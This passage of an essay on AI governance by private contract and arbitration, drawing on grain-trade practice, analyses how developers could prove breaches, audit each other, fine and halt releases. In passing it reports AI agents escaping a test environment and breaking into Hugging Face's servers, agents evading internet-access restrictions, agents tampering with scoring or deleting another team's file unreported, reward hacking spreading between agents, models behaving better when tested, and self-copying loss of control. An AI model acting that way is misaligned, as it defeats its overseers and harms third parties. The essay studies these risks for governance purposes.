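Public hearings and outside claimants do nothing about developers that have not signed, but suppliers could press those developers to join by making signature a condition of doing business. Developers of the most capable models need advanced chips and large data centres, which few companies can provide. If these suppliers required every large customer to sign, most new entrants would have little choice. Ordinary commercial pressure does not usually invalidate consent, although suppliers that jointly refused to serve non-signatories could face problems under competition law.

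Customers have less influence over developers that give their models away. Airbnb and DoorDash, for example, had no supply contract that they could use to demand safety testing. This may be changing, because the House Homeland Security Committee reports that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A large American company could then ask for a promise about testing, but it might not. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House*, quotes the cybersecurity expert Mark Montgomery, who expects companies and utilities to "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost".

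Governments are large customers too, and may care more about safety. The committees recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and creating an "AI bill of materials". A government could instead buy only from developers that have signed the safety agreement, wherever they are based. That might persuade companies that want public contracts to sign, but it would not stop a criminal from downloading a model.

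### Who may decide how much risk others bear

Even if every important developer signed, the developers alone would be deciding how much risk everyone else must bear. This is the democratic deficit that Hadfield and Clark identify. For example, requiring a year of testing instead of sixty days would leave less danger but delay useful products for longer. Hadfield and Freedman add in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that self-regulation can weaken political support for binding rules by creating an appearance of accountability.

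One could reply that a strict private rule is still better than none. The sixty-day rule takes nothing away from the hospital, which can still sue A in court, and without the rule A could have released the model at once. In *The Case for Private AI Governance*, published in The Regulatory Review, Kevin Frazier goes further and argues that private governance can be more accountable than state law, because customers can reward companies whose rules they prefer. But the hospital may never have been A's customer, and a common rule for all the leading developers would remove the choice between rules that Frazier relies on. He also concedes that some companies prefer to keep their experiments with rules out of public view.

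The simpler reply is sound as long as the private rule only adds to the law, but it would fail if legislators used the rule to limit outsiders' rights. California's bill SB-813, which stalled in 2025, would have protected developers from certain injury claims if they followed a licensed private body's standards. Hadfield and Freedman describe a later Ohio bill under which a developer that submitted to checks by a licensed body would be presumed to have taken reasonable care, unless the claimant proved otherwise. If a law treated the developers' agreement the same way, the hospital would find it harder to sue a company that had waited the full sixty days, even if sixty days was far too short. Developers could state in the agreement that it does not limit anyone's legal rights, but they could still lobby for a law that did.

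The reply also assumes that the alternative to a private rule is no rule. If the agreement led legislators to abandon a law that would have covered every developer, the hospital could end up worse off.

In a Dispatch article on SB-813, *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, Anton Leicht objects that private governance mostly acts after the harm, and that private regulators have no legal power to step in earlier. He would accept it only alongside a stronger state. Developers could partly meet this objection by agreeing to let arbitrators halt their releases. But the agreement would not bind a company that refused to sign, and only a government could stop that company's release against its will.

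## Finding and proving a breach

Before arbitrators can halt a release, somebody has to notice the breach and prove it. In the grain trade, the buyer usually notices because the buyer receives the wheat. AI developers deliver nothing to one another, so one could break a safety rule for months without its rivals noticing.

### Sealed samples and final certificates

Suppose the Romanian seller ships 25,000 tonnes of wheat to the Egyptian miller on GAFTA's terms. Under GAFTA's *Sampling Rules No. 124* (2025), inspectors must divide the cargo into ten lots and take at least 40 scoops from each, if possible while the wheat is flowing into the ship. They then mix the scoops and reduce them to five sets of three samples. One sample in each set goes to a laboratory, one is for a possible arbitration, and one is spare.

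The buyer and the seller can each appoint an inspector from GAFTA's register, and both sides seal every sample. The buyer then doesn't have to trust the seller to store the samples, since nobody can open one without breaking a seal. If one side refuses to take part, the other must call in a replacement inspector from the register, and the side that refused pays the extra cost.

A laboratory report of 11 per cent protein therefore gives the miller good evidence. Under GAFTA's *Arbitration Rules No. 125* (2026), the miller has up to a year to bring a claim. Three GAFTA-qualified arbitrators with no interest in the deal can decide it on written evidence alone, and either side may appeal to a board of five. The deadline used to be only 21 days for most claims in which the arbitrators had to examine the samples themselves (GAFTA, 2023).

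Many contracts avoid this argument by making the inspector's certificate at loading final. In *Toepfer v Continental Grain*, an English case described in Grain Disputes' *Quality Final at Loading. Final Means Final. Almost*, the inspector admitted a mistake and the buyer still lost. Traders presumably accept this because they prefer a quick answer to an occasional price reduction. AI developers should be more wary of final certificates, because a buyer only loses some money on a wrongly passed cargo, while a dangerous model that an evaluator wrongly clears stays dangerous until somebody reopens the question.

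### Evidence inside an AI company

In the hospital example, Company A's early release would be easy to prove because the release date is public. B could also test A's released models, as any customer can. But B cannot see A's training runs, its security or the models it uses only internally, and a breach there may not cause harm for months, if ever.

Even activity on the open internet can escape notice. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu et al., 2026) reported that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had used a web security service to get around restrictions on their internet access. It linked some of this activity to agents previously attributed to OpenAI. The activity went back to at least 6 March, at least two months before the earliest incident then known, but the findings came out only in late September.

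Three likely duties show what a tribunal would need.

| Duty | What the tribunal would have to establish | Main evidence | Why the evidence may fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a required test before release | The company tested the same version that it released, by the agreed method and in time | Dated test logs, a record identifying the exact model, the evaluators' receipt | The testers may have made little effort to find problems |
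| Keep the weights secure | The agreed controls were in place and working throughout the period | Access records, security audits, staff testimony | A skilled intruder may have erased the traces; a theft can happen despite good controls |
| Not use a model internally before clearance | Nobody used the model for anything except permitted tests | Computing records, access logs, staff testimony | The records may be incomplete, and ordinary work can look like testing |

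The last duty is the hardest to check because the tribunal would need to know it had seen all the records. A company that rents its computers leaves some evidence with their owner, much as a wheat seller leaves evidence with the carrier. A company with its own data centres may hold all the evidence itself.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that this secrecy makes it hard to verify safety claims or establish who is liable for harm. It proposes duties to document safety work, drawing on practice in nuclear energy, aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare. Developers could also copy the grain trade's seals. Each evening a company could compute a short code from its logs, called a digital fingerprint, and deposit it with the arbitration body. The code would not reveal the logs' contents, but it would no longer match them if anyone altered them later. It would not expose a log that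 was false or incomplete when the company made it.

Arbitrators in commercial cases usually ask whether a fact is more likely than not. B might be unable to meet even that standard if A held all the records. The agreement could therefore make A prove that it complied, much as a seller must produce the right documents to be paid under a letter of credit. For example, it could forbid a release without a certificate from the evaluators, so that a missing certificate would itself be a breach.

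The standard could also depend on what B was asking for. A reasonable suspicion might be enough for an inspection, which would take up some of an innocent company's staff time. Wrongly expelling A from the agreement would be much more damaging, so the arbitrators should want stronger evidence.

### How far to trust a test result

A certificate that a company ran a test does not show that its model is safe. Much depends on how thoroughly the testers looked. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, a tester who tries it 100 times has about a 37% chance of seeing nothing wrong. With 500 tries, the chance falls below 1%. These figures assume that the runs are independent and that the tester recognises misbehaviour, which is not always easy. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than in ordinary use.

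Models differ in how often they cheat on ordinary tasks, according to a test in a public tracker that the security startup Gray Swan launched in December. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary that the agent should respect (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store, deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

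The cheating test in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and averages each one's results over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Among Google's models, Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, while Faisal gives 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Because one company's models can differ this much, a tribunal would need results for the particular model in dispute, not just evidence that the company generally tests its models well.

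Other test conditions could produce different figures. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A developer could therefore test its model alone, honestly report a low rate of cheating, and then sell the model to customers who run it in teams.

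Testers can miss cheating as well. The UK's AI Security Institute used an automated monitor to read models' reasoning and actions, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. The institute also warns that more capable models could cheat in ways that are harder to detect, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

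A contract can deal with some of this by fixing the number of runs, the tools and the conditions, including work in teams. Arbitrators could then check whether a company followed the method without deciding whether its model was safe. The secrecy of the test questions would be harder to deal with. Gray Swan keeps its questions private so that they do not end up in the models' training data. But a developer accused of failing a test would want to see the questions, and a court could refuse to enforce an award based on secret ones. A neutral expert could review the whole test while the developer saw the full record of only the runs it had failed. The questions the developer had seen would then have to be replaced.

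### Auditors whom developers choose and pay

Inspectors in the grain trade also work for companies with an interest in the result. This can work because the buyer and the seller want different results, and each can send its own inspector to watch the other's. When a developer hires its own auditor, there is no opposing party to send a second one. The six signatories of the White House accord must hire auditors by 31 December, and those auditors will work without this check.

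*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay by the Institute for Law & AI published in AI Frontiers, makes a similar objection to proposals for state-licensed verifiers. Under most of these proposals, developers would choose and pay the organisations that certify them, so a strict verifier could lose business to a lenient one. The essay proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimated a danger would lose its own capital, so it would have good reason to assess the risks carefully.

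Insurers may care more about safety than the companies they insure. LawAI gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which also protects the neighbours. Its owner gains only part of the benefit, but an insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood gains most of it. There is a precedent in Philadelphia, where Benjamin Franklin founded a fire insurance mutual in 1752. It encouraged building in brick and helped improve the firefighters' equipment, according to Trout, Dattani and Kvist in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*.

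Fathom, a non-profit organisation that promotes verifiers, points to the same technical deficit in government as Hadfield and Clark. Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers* reports that Fathom proposes a market of verifiers that the government would authorise. The government could withdraw a lenient verifier's authorisation, which would weaken the incentive to please clients. But it would first have to discover that the verifier was lenient, and developers would still be paying the verifiers.

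Insurers are reluctant to cover AI risks. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, and another insurer called the technology too much of a "black box", according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether the promised controls exist. It adds that cyber insurance took about twenty years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security.

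This last criticism mainly concerns businesses that use AI. A frontier developer could let its insurer inspect everything, and compulsory insurance would give the developer a strong reason to do so. Rare disasters are a greater problem. Philadelphia's insurers saw plenty of fires, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes to base a premium on. An insurer also cannot lose more than its capital, so it has little reason to care whether a disaster costs ten times that amount or a thousand times. Compulsory insurance seems more useful against frequent, moderate losses, and even then somebody has to inspect the developer.

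Developers that bound one another by contract could make auditors independent more simply. They could pay for audits through a common fund, and the arbitration body could assign auditors from a register for a fixed term. A developer could object to an auditor with links to a rival but could not choose the replacement. Rivals could also send an observer, as the buyer does at the port, but it would have to be an outside expert whom the audited company could trust with its secrets.

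### Access by invitation

Even an independent auditor can judge only what it sees. In July, OpenAI revealed that a group of its agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. OpenAI let the evaluator METR investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR employees and a contractor spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI set the period they could investigate, from 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies.

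The first visit was meant to last two days, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice after they raised questions about its data. The second time, it supplied a more complete set of records, and METR says the broader data greatly strengthened its report. METR took no fee, although it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. It states that, apart from exceptions it notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. OpenAI was more open than the law required, but it could have refused the return visits. An agreement between developers would have to give investigators a right to return until they had what they needed.

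Investigators also depend on employees who will talk to them. In early October, The Wall Street Journal first reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. They had allegedly passed confidential material to an outside safety organisation (Bot Mutiny, *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing*, 2026). The two sides disagree about the reason for the dismissals. OpenAI says an investigation found that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. It has not published the details (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

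The researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak says that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told he was fired for how he did it. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Chan reports that the researchers also fear the way OpenAI has talked about the case has discouraged their former colleagues from disagreeing openly.

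Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company may have good reasons to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, but it could also use such a policy to punish an employee for being too frank. Whatever happened at OpenAI, employees elsewhere may now hesitate to answer an auditor's questions. Developers could reduce the uncertainty if their agreement listed what staff may tell an auditor and through which channel, and let arbitrators decide whether a disclosure was within those limits. A company could then not dismiss an employee for answering the auditor honestly, though it could still dismiss one for leaking to a newspaper.

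### What state laws let outsiders check

Some American states give public officials limited access to information about what AI companies do internally. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act lets developers design their own safety practices, but it requires them to disclose evidence about those practices and authorizes government bodies to verify their claims. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and others (2026), calls this combination flexibility with independent accountability. The report says the law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois.

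The California act also addresses internal use, where a breach is hardest to prove. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must also report serious safety incidents, and the act protects certain employees who report dangers. But a company's own summary is much weaker evidence than an inspection, rivals do not receive it, and the act does not require an independent audit. Ziosi and colleagues say California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents. Private arbitrators could ask a developer for its reports to the state and compare them with its internal records, and any contradiction would be useful evidence.

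### Examining a model behind closed doors

JAMS, a large American arbitration provider, already has a procedure for inspecting AI models. Its *Artificial Intelligence Disputes Clause and Rules* (2024) apply when the parties choose them. JAMS proposes arbitrators with a suitable technical background. The company that owns the model sets up a secure environment where one or more experts may examine the model, its software, its hardware and its training data, but may not remove anything. The opposing company may not inspect these itself, and a standard protective order can restrict access to some commercial secrets to its lawyers, according to JD Supra's *JAMS unveils new arbitration rules for artificial intelligence disputes*.

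Letting only an expert bound to confidentiality inspect a company's methods is a sensible way for rivals to litigate about secrets. *The Case for Keeping AI Disputes Out of Court* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, recommends arbitration to protect secrets and cites a case in which a court ordered OpenAI to hand over a training dataset, though under seal. A company that fears losing its methods to a competitor will probably fight this kind of inspection less hard.

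However, several details would work badly in a safety case. Under JAMS's rules, the arbitrator must appoint a neutral expert if both sides ask for one, so A might avoid one by not asking. Companies normally need not search backup systems or produce metadata, such as the record of when someone changed a file, unless the other side shows a compelling need. Such records may be the best evidence in a dispute over whether A used a model too early. B also cannot win simply because A fails to appear, since the arbitrator must still require evidence from B. Arbitrators may change these procedures for good cause, but developers would do better to change them in the agreement.

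The strongest tool against an uncooperative company is the adverse inference. If A disobeys an order to produce its logs, the arbitrator may assume that they would have hurt its case, and in extreme cases may decide the disputed issue against it. This works well if the arbitrator knows which logs are missing, but does little against a company that has concealed a whole series of experiments.

Speed is another concern. The JAMS rules allow 75 days after the first conference to gather ordinary evidence, up to 60 more before the hearing starts, and 30 after it closes to issue the award. Half a year is quick for a commercial dispute, but a developer could release another model or two in that time, so arbitrators would also need the power to order an inspection or a halt within days.

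The rules are also stricter about secrecy than JAMS's general rules, which require only JAMS and the arbitrator to keep a case confidential. The parties and their lawyers must also keep the proceeding and the award confidential, as JAMS's *Dispute Resolution in the AI Age* explains, except where the law requires disclosure or when someone takes the award to court.

Suppose A's model escapes from a test environment through a flaw in widely used software. A's engineers stop it in time, but B later brings a claim because A reported the escape late. During the case, the experts find the flaw, A repairs it, and B learns of it. C uses the same software but is not a party to the case, so nobody tells C. Grain traders lose little when an award about one cargo stays private, because the next cargo is sampled separately. For AI developers, learning what caused a near miss may matter more than the award.

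JAMS lets parties agree on different procedures, so the developers could require arbitrators to send every signatory, and a public safety institute, a technical warning within days of finding such a flaw. The warning could leave out A's name and anything that would help an attacker before the others had repaired their systems. Companies might then report fewer near misses because they feared giving evidence against themselves. The agreement could promise that a prompt and honest report would not count as proof of a breach, but still let arbitrators rely on the company's logs.

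## Compensation after the fact and harm that cannot be undone

Once B has proved that A broke a rule, the arbitrators decide what A must do about it. In commerce they usually order the loser to pay damages, a sum meant to put the injured party where it would have been if the loser had kept its promise. Suppose wheat with 12.5 per cent protein sells for $260 a tonne in Alexandria and wheat with 11 per cent for $248. The miller's 25,000 tonnes are then worth $300,000 less than the wheat the Romanian seller promised. If the seller pays that sum, the miller can buy stronger wheat to blend in, and ends up about as well off as if the cargo had been right.

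This remedy assumes that someone can measure the loss, that the injured party is alive to claim, and that the company responsible can pay. These assumptions usually hold in a dispute over wheat, but they might not hold after a serious AI accident. Courts put figures on individual deaths, but they have never had to do so for an engineered epidemic, and many of the people with the strongest claims would be dead. If the accident killed everyone, there would be no claimants and no court. A company could run out of money long before the harm reached that scale, and economists have studied how this affects its behaviour.

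### Why a company may ignore most of the risk

Someone who cannot pay all that a court orders is "judgment-proof". Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that such people take too little care. A person with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, since either would take everything. An electric utility with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because it cannot lose more than its $100 million.

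The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that a company's model causes $10 trillion of harm, a little less than a tenth of the world's annual economic output. The expected harm is $10 billion. If the company has assets of $1 trillion, it can pay at most that much, so its expected liability is $1 billion, a tenth of the expected harm.

Suppose the company could halve the risk by spending $3 billion more on testing. This would reduce the expected harm by $5 billion, so it would be worth doing. But it would reduce the company's expected liability by only $0.5 billion, so a company that considered only its own money would not do it. In Shavell's model, the best level of care minimises x + p(x)L, where x is the cost of care, p(x) is the chance of an accident with that much care, and L is the loss. A company whose assets y are smaller than L minimises x + p(x)y instead,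 and takes no care at all if y is small enough.

The example assumes that a court is certain to hold the company liable, that the company has no insurance, and that it cares only about its average financial result. It also assumes the company could turn all its assets into cash after the disaster, which is optimistic because much of an AI developer's value depends on its customers' confidence. If the company could escape liability or its value collapsed, it would bear even less than a tenth of the risk. But executives may fear bankruptcy more than the averages justify, and they would have to live through the disaster like everyone else. These motives may well make them careful, though the second would exist without any law of damages.

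Shavell found the problem less severe under a negligence rule, which frees a company from liability if it took proper care. Suppose the extra testing costs $0.8 billion instead of $3 billion. Under strict liability, which makes a company pay however careful it was, testing saves the company only $0.5 billion, so it does not test. If the testing counts as proper care under a negligence rule, it saves the company the whole $1 billion of expected liability, so the company tests. An agreement between developers would work in much the same way, since a company that ran the required tests would not have breached it. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later analysis, reverses Shavell's ranking of the two rules when care costs money rather than effort. In this example, though, the testing costs less than a thousandth of the company's assets, which is too little to change the result.

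Some AI disasters would be smaller. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines whether developers could pay damages of about $20 billion, which insurers could feasibly cover in full or in large part. The company in the example could pay fifty times that amount, so ordinary liability would give it good reason to prevent such an accident. Liability is a weak deterrent when the harm exceeds the company's assets, and safety standards are most needed to prevent disasters of that size.

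Developers could write some of Shavell's remedies into a contract. One is compulsory insurance, but a fully insured company has no financial reason to take precautions that its insurer cannot observe. Parent companies could also guarantee their subsidiaries' debts, so that nobody could put a risky project into a company with few assets. Shavell also considers criminal penalties, but arbitrators cannot impose them.

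Direct regulation is the remedy closest to a safety standard, since it requires precautions before anyone is hurt. Shavell warns that it works only as well as the regulator's knowledge allows. Regulation also doesn't make companies pay for the risk that remains after they follow the rules, so they may still build too many dangerous things.

### A fixed sum for a missed test

A contract can fix in advance what a company owes for a breach, whether or not any harm follows. Lawyers call this sum liquidated damages. Suppose A makes $4 million in profit for each day it releases a model early, and the agreement charges $5 million for each day missing from the sixty-day test. If A releases after ten days of testing, it gains $200 million and owes $250 million, and nobody has to work out what B lost or whether the model was dangerous.

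The charge has to be larger if the breach is easy to hide. If other members would catch only one secret breach in ten, the charge for a breach worth $200 million to A must be more than $2 billion.

Courts may refuse to enforce a sum that they regard as a penalty. English judges used to ask mainly whether the sum was a genuine estimate of the loss. The UK Supreme Court adopted a looser test in *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015). A sum is now a penalty if it is "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" that the injured party has in performance. In a case decided with that one, a motorist called Beavis objected to an £85 charge for overstaying the two-hour limit in a shopping centre's car park by almost an hour. The court upheld the charge by six to one because the owners had a legitimate interest, beyond recovering any loss, in keeping spaces free for other shoppers.

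That decision is encouraging for developers. B may lose little when A skips a test, but it has held back its own models in return for A's promise, and an accident at A could bring harsh new laws for the whole industry. It is less clear whether a court would also count B's concern for strangers as a legitimate interest. The agreement should therefore state why its members want each rule. Even then, a court would probably refuse to enforce a $10 billion charge for a report that was one day late.

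The first case suggests another way to draft the rule. Makdessi had sold a controlling stake in an advertising group and promised not to compete with it. When he broke that promise, he lost the last two instalments of the price under the contract. The court treated the instalments as part of a price he had to earn, so the rule against penalties did not apply. Developers could likewise pay into a common fund each year and earn a refund for each completed test. But English courts look at the substance of a clause, so calling a fine a lost refund would not be enough.

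Other countries have similar limits. American courts generally ask whether the agreed sum is reasonable given the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it. French judges can reduce a sum that is manifestly excessive, and the UNIDROIT Principles let arbitrators reduce one that is "grossly excessive". Arbitrators would apply whichever law the developers had chosen, so the developers would be sensible to choose one that lets an agreed sum protect interests beyond compensation.

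### Money set aside before anything goes wrong

The winner still has to collect the money. Developers could make this easier by placing money in escrow, where a neutral holder such as a bank keeps it and pays it out on agreed conditions. If each member deposited $500 million when it joined, the bank could pay B as soon as it received the arbitrators' award, and B would not have to look for A's property in several countries. Emergency arbitrators have also occasionally ordered payments into escrow, as in two of the first 80 emergency cases at the ICC, according to its *Emergency Arbitrator Proceedings* (2019).

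Escrow makes payment more certain, but no deposit could cover the $10 trillion disaster, which is ten times everything the company owns. The rule against penalties can also apply to a deposit that a company forfeits for a breach.

Deposits can keep out smaller companies too. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, points out that asset requirements may wrongly exclude parties with little money. A $500 million deposit would be trivial for a company worth $1 trillion and impossible for most start-ups. Deposits proportional to each company's spending on computing power would be fairer, and would roughly track how dangerous its models could be.

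### Tribunals and release dates

Interest makes up for a late payment of damages, but an order to hold back a model is useful only if it arrives in time. ICC cases that ended in a final award in 2025 had lasted 27 months on average, with a median of 23. The year before, the average was 26 months and the median 22, according to HSF Kramer (2025), so ordinary cases are not getting faster. Ordinary cases at Milan's arbitration chamber were much shorter, averaging 11.9 months in 2025, according to Camera Arbitrale's *Beyond Judgements. Toward solutions*.

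Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5.2, on 9 November 2026 (Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*), two months after Fable 5.1 (Vonk 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*). At that pace, Anthropic would release about thirteen new versions during an average ICC case. Two months is the interval between upgrades at one company, and entirely new models may take longer. But even if the interval were a year, arbitrators would often rule on a model that its developer had already replaced.

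The ICC's *Highly Expedited Arbitration Provisions*, new in 2026, offer a faster procedure, with a final award due within three months of the first case conference. Every party must agree to use them, and the single arbitrator can refuse all requests for documents. The procedure would suit a dispute about a release date, but not one about what A did with a model internally. No other party can join the case later, so the hospital could not join a claim that B had started.

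| Procedure | Time | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ICC arbitration | 27 months on average in 2025 | Far slower than model releases |
| Ordinary arbitration in Milan | 11.9 months on average in 2025 | Still slower than many releases |
| ICC expedited procedure | Six months from the first case conference | 35% of awards in 2025 were late |
| ICC highly expedited procedure | Three months from the first case conference | Needs every party's consent |
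| ICC emergency arbitrator | 15 days after receiving the file | Only a temporary order |
| Preliminary order in Singapore | 24 hours | Expires after a fixed period |

These official limits leave out some of the waiting. In the ordinary expedited procedure, appointing the tribunal alone took about three months on average (Mondaq's *A faster path to resolution*). Emergency arbitrators keep much closer to their deadline. Of the 70 orders in the ICC's early cases, 33 came within 15 days, another 32 came within 19 days, and the slowest took 30 days.

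Since June 2026, emergency arbitrators at the ICC have also been able to issue a preliminary order without first telling the other side, for example to stop it destroying evidence. They must then promptly hear that side and can withdraw the order (ICC, 2026). The ICC sets no deadline for such orders, whereas Singapore's arbitration centre sets one of 24 hours, according to Bar and Bench's *2026 ICC Arbitration Rules*.

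### Ordering a company to stop

Suppose A announces that it will release a model in three weeks, and B learns that A has skipped the outside tests. B can ask for an emergency arbitrator, who could order A to hold the model back until a full tribunal has heard the case. In 2025, ICC emergency arbitrators issued 25 orders, of which fifteen dismissed the request, six granted it in full and four granted it in part.

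Emergency arbitrators have no fixed list of conditions for granting an order. They nearly always ask whether the matter can wait for the full tribunal, and often whether the applicant has a reasonable case and would otherwise suffer serious harm. Some also weigh that harm against the harm an order would do to the other side. The 2006 version of UNCITRAL's Model Law requires the applicant to show harm that damages could not adequately repair.

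B could fail on this last point because its own harm is lost sales, which money can repair. The people whom money could not compensate are not parties to the case. One early ICC arbitrator considered whether an order would harm the public interest, but developers should not count on others doing the same. Their agreement should require arbitrators to consider harm to outsiders, and should state that the members regard the release of an untested model as irreparable harm.

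Emergency arbitrators also avoid deciding the whole dispute in advance. An order to delay a release keeps things as they are, and the full tribunal can lift it. B would be much less likely to get an emergency order to delete the model, since nobody could reverse the deletion.

The ICC's study of its early cases found that most parties obey emergency orders, partly because defiance could count against them before the full tribunal. That risk may not deter a company that expects to gain more from a release than it could lose in the arbitration. If A refused to obey, B would need a court to enforce the order, and courts' powers over temporary orders vary more than their powers over final awards. Many lawyers doubt that the New York Convention covers temporary orders. Among the countries the ICC surveyed, only Hong Kong, New Zealand and Singapore had laws in 2019 that mentioned emergency arbitrators.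 England added such a law in 2025. American courts have enforced emergency decisions as they would ordinary awards, including one in a dispute between Yahoo and Microsoft, but the ICC thought French courts were unlikely to do so.

B could also go straight to a judge for a temporary order, and would have to if the order needed to bind someone outside the agreement, such as the cloud company that hosts A's model. Judges and arbitrators can also work together. In a 2011 Oklahoma case, the judge kept a temporary restraining order in place to give an emergency arbitrator time to consider the dispute properly. This would suit a safety case well, because a judge can act at once but may know little about AI, while an expert arbitrator needs a few days.

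Governments can stop a model without any of this. Gangwar (2026) notes in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that earlier Fable and Mythos models were pulled because of government directives.

### Which breaches arbitrators can put right

If a developer misses the deadline for reporting an incident, the arbitrators can order it to send the report and pay for each day of delay. The report is usually still useful, unless another company has already had the same accident. The arbitrators can also order the developer to undergo an audit it missed, although the auditor may find less after several months.

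An emergency arbitrator is perhaps most useful when a developer's security is weak. If an inspector finds that one employee alone can copy a model's weights, an order to fix this within days could prevent a theft. The developer pays for the repair, and nobody has lost anything yet.

If a developer offers a model only through its own website or cloud service, arbitrators can order the developer to withdraw it, which stops further misuse but doesn't reverse any harm already done. If the developer has published the weights, or thieves have taken them, withdrawal can't stop further misuse either, because nobody can recall all the copies. Damages might punish the developer, but they wouldn't reduce the danger from that model.

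Arbitration can do least about loss of control, where people can no longer stop or correct a model, perhaps because it has copied itself to computers its developer cannot reach. An order would bind A, but A might be unable to carry it out. Fifteen days would also be far too long. Anthropic reports that its newest models formalised the famously long proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A model working that fast against its developer's wishes could do a great deal before the emergency arbitrator had read the file. For published weights and loss of control, the arbitrators therefore have to act on an earlier breach, such as a skipped test or an unsafe training environment.

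### Small fines against large disasters

Fines for such earlier breaches avoid much of the judgment-proof problem. The company that could halve its risk with $3 billion of testing had little reason to, because the testing reduced its expected liability by only $0.5 billion. If it owed $4 billion for skipping the tests, and the other members were sure to notice, it would run them. It could pay $4 billion out of $1 trillion. The fine has to exceed what the company saves by breaking the rule, which may be thousands of times less than the harm the rule prevents.

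This is a good argument for routine duties, and it shows how developers could use contracts to get some of the benefits of direct regulation. But the approach depends on choosing the right precautions. If the required tests cannot detect the danger, fining companies that skip them only ensures that every company runs useless tests. A rich company might also treat the fine as a fee for early release, so the arbitrators would need the power to stop the release as well as fine the company.

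The fine needed to deter a breach also depends on the chance of detection. If the other members would notice only one breach in ten, the fine for skipping $3 billion of testing would have to exceed $30 billion, and a court might well call that a penalty. For the most valuable breaches, the company's assets again limit how much a fine can deter. A company with $1 trillion and a one-in-ten chance of detection faces an expected fine of at most $100 billion, even if the fine takes everything it owns. If it believed that secretly training a stronger model would give it a lead worth $200 billion, no fine could deter it, and the other developers would have to threaten it with something besides money.

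## Expulsion and loss of reputation as penalties

Merchants could threaten to stop dealing with anyone who cheated. The cheat would then lose future profits, without a court having to impose the penalty. If those profits are large enough, an agreement becomes self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps it because it would lose more than it gained from a breach.

Suppose a grain merchant could make $1 million by breaking a contract, but every other merchant would then shun it for good, at a cost of $100,000 a year. Later losses matter less to the merchant than immediate ones. The discount factor, d, measures how much less. If d is 0.95, a dollar next year is worth 95 cents today. A loss of L in every later year is then worth L·d + L·d² + L·d³ and so on, which adds up to L·d/(1−d). The merchant keeps the contract if its one-off gain, g, is no larger than that:

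g ≤ L·d/(1−d)

With d = 0.95, the limit is 19L. Being shunned would cost this merchant $1.9 million in present value, so it keeps its word. The figures are illustrative.

The condition depends on other merchants hearing about the breach and then refusing to deal with the offender. Neither is certain when traders come from many towns and seldom meet twice.

### A judge who keeps records

*The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) explains how traders at the medieval fairs of Champagne might trust one another even though a merchant could show a sample, promise to deliver the rest later and never come back.

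Milgrom and colleagues treat each deal as a prisoners' dilemma. Two honest traders earn 1 each, and two cheats earn nothing. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns more than 1, and the partner makes a loss. Two traders who deal with each other often can stay honest if each starts honestly and then copies what the other did last time. Milgrom and colleagues prove that honesty can last even if the same two traders never meet again, as long as everyone knows how everyone else has behaved, because the next merchant can punish a cheat on behalf of the last one. If traders know nothing about a new partner's past, they all cheat every time.

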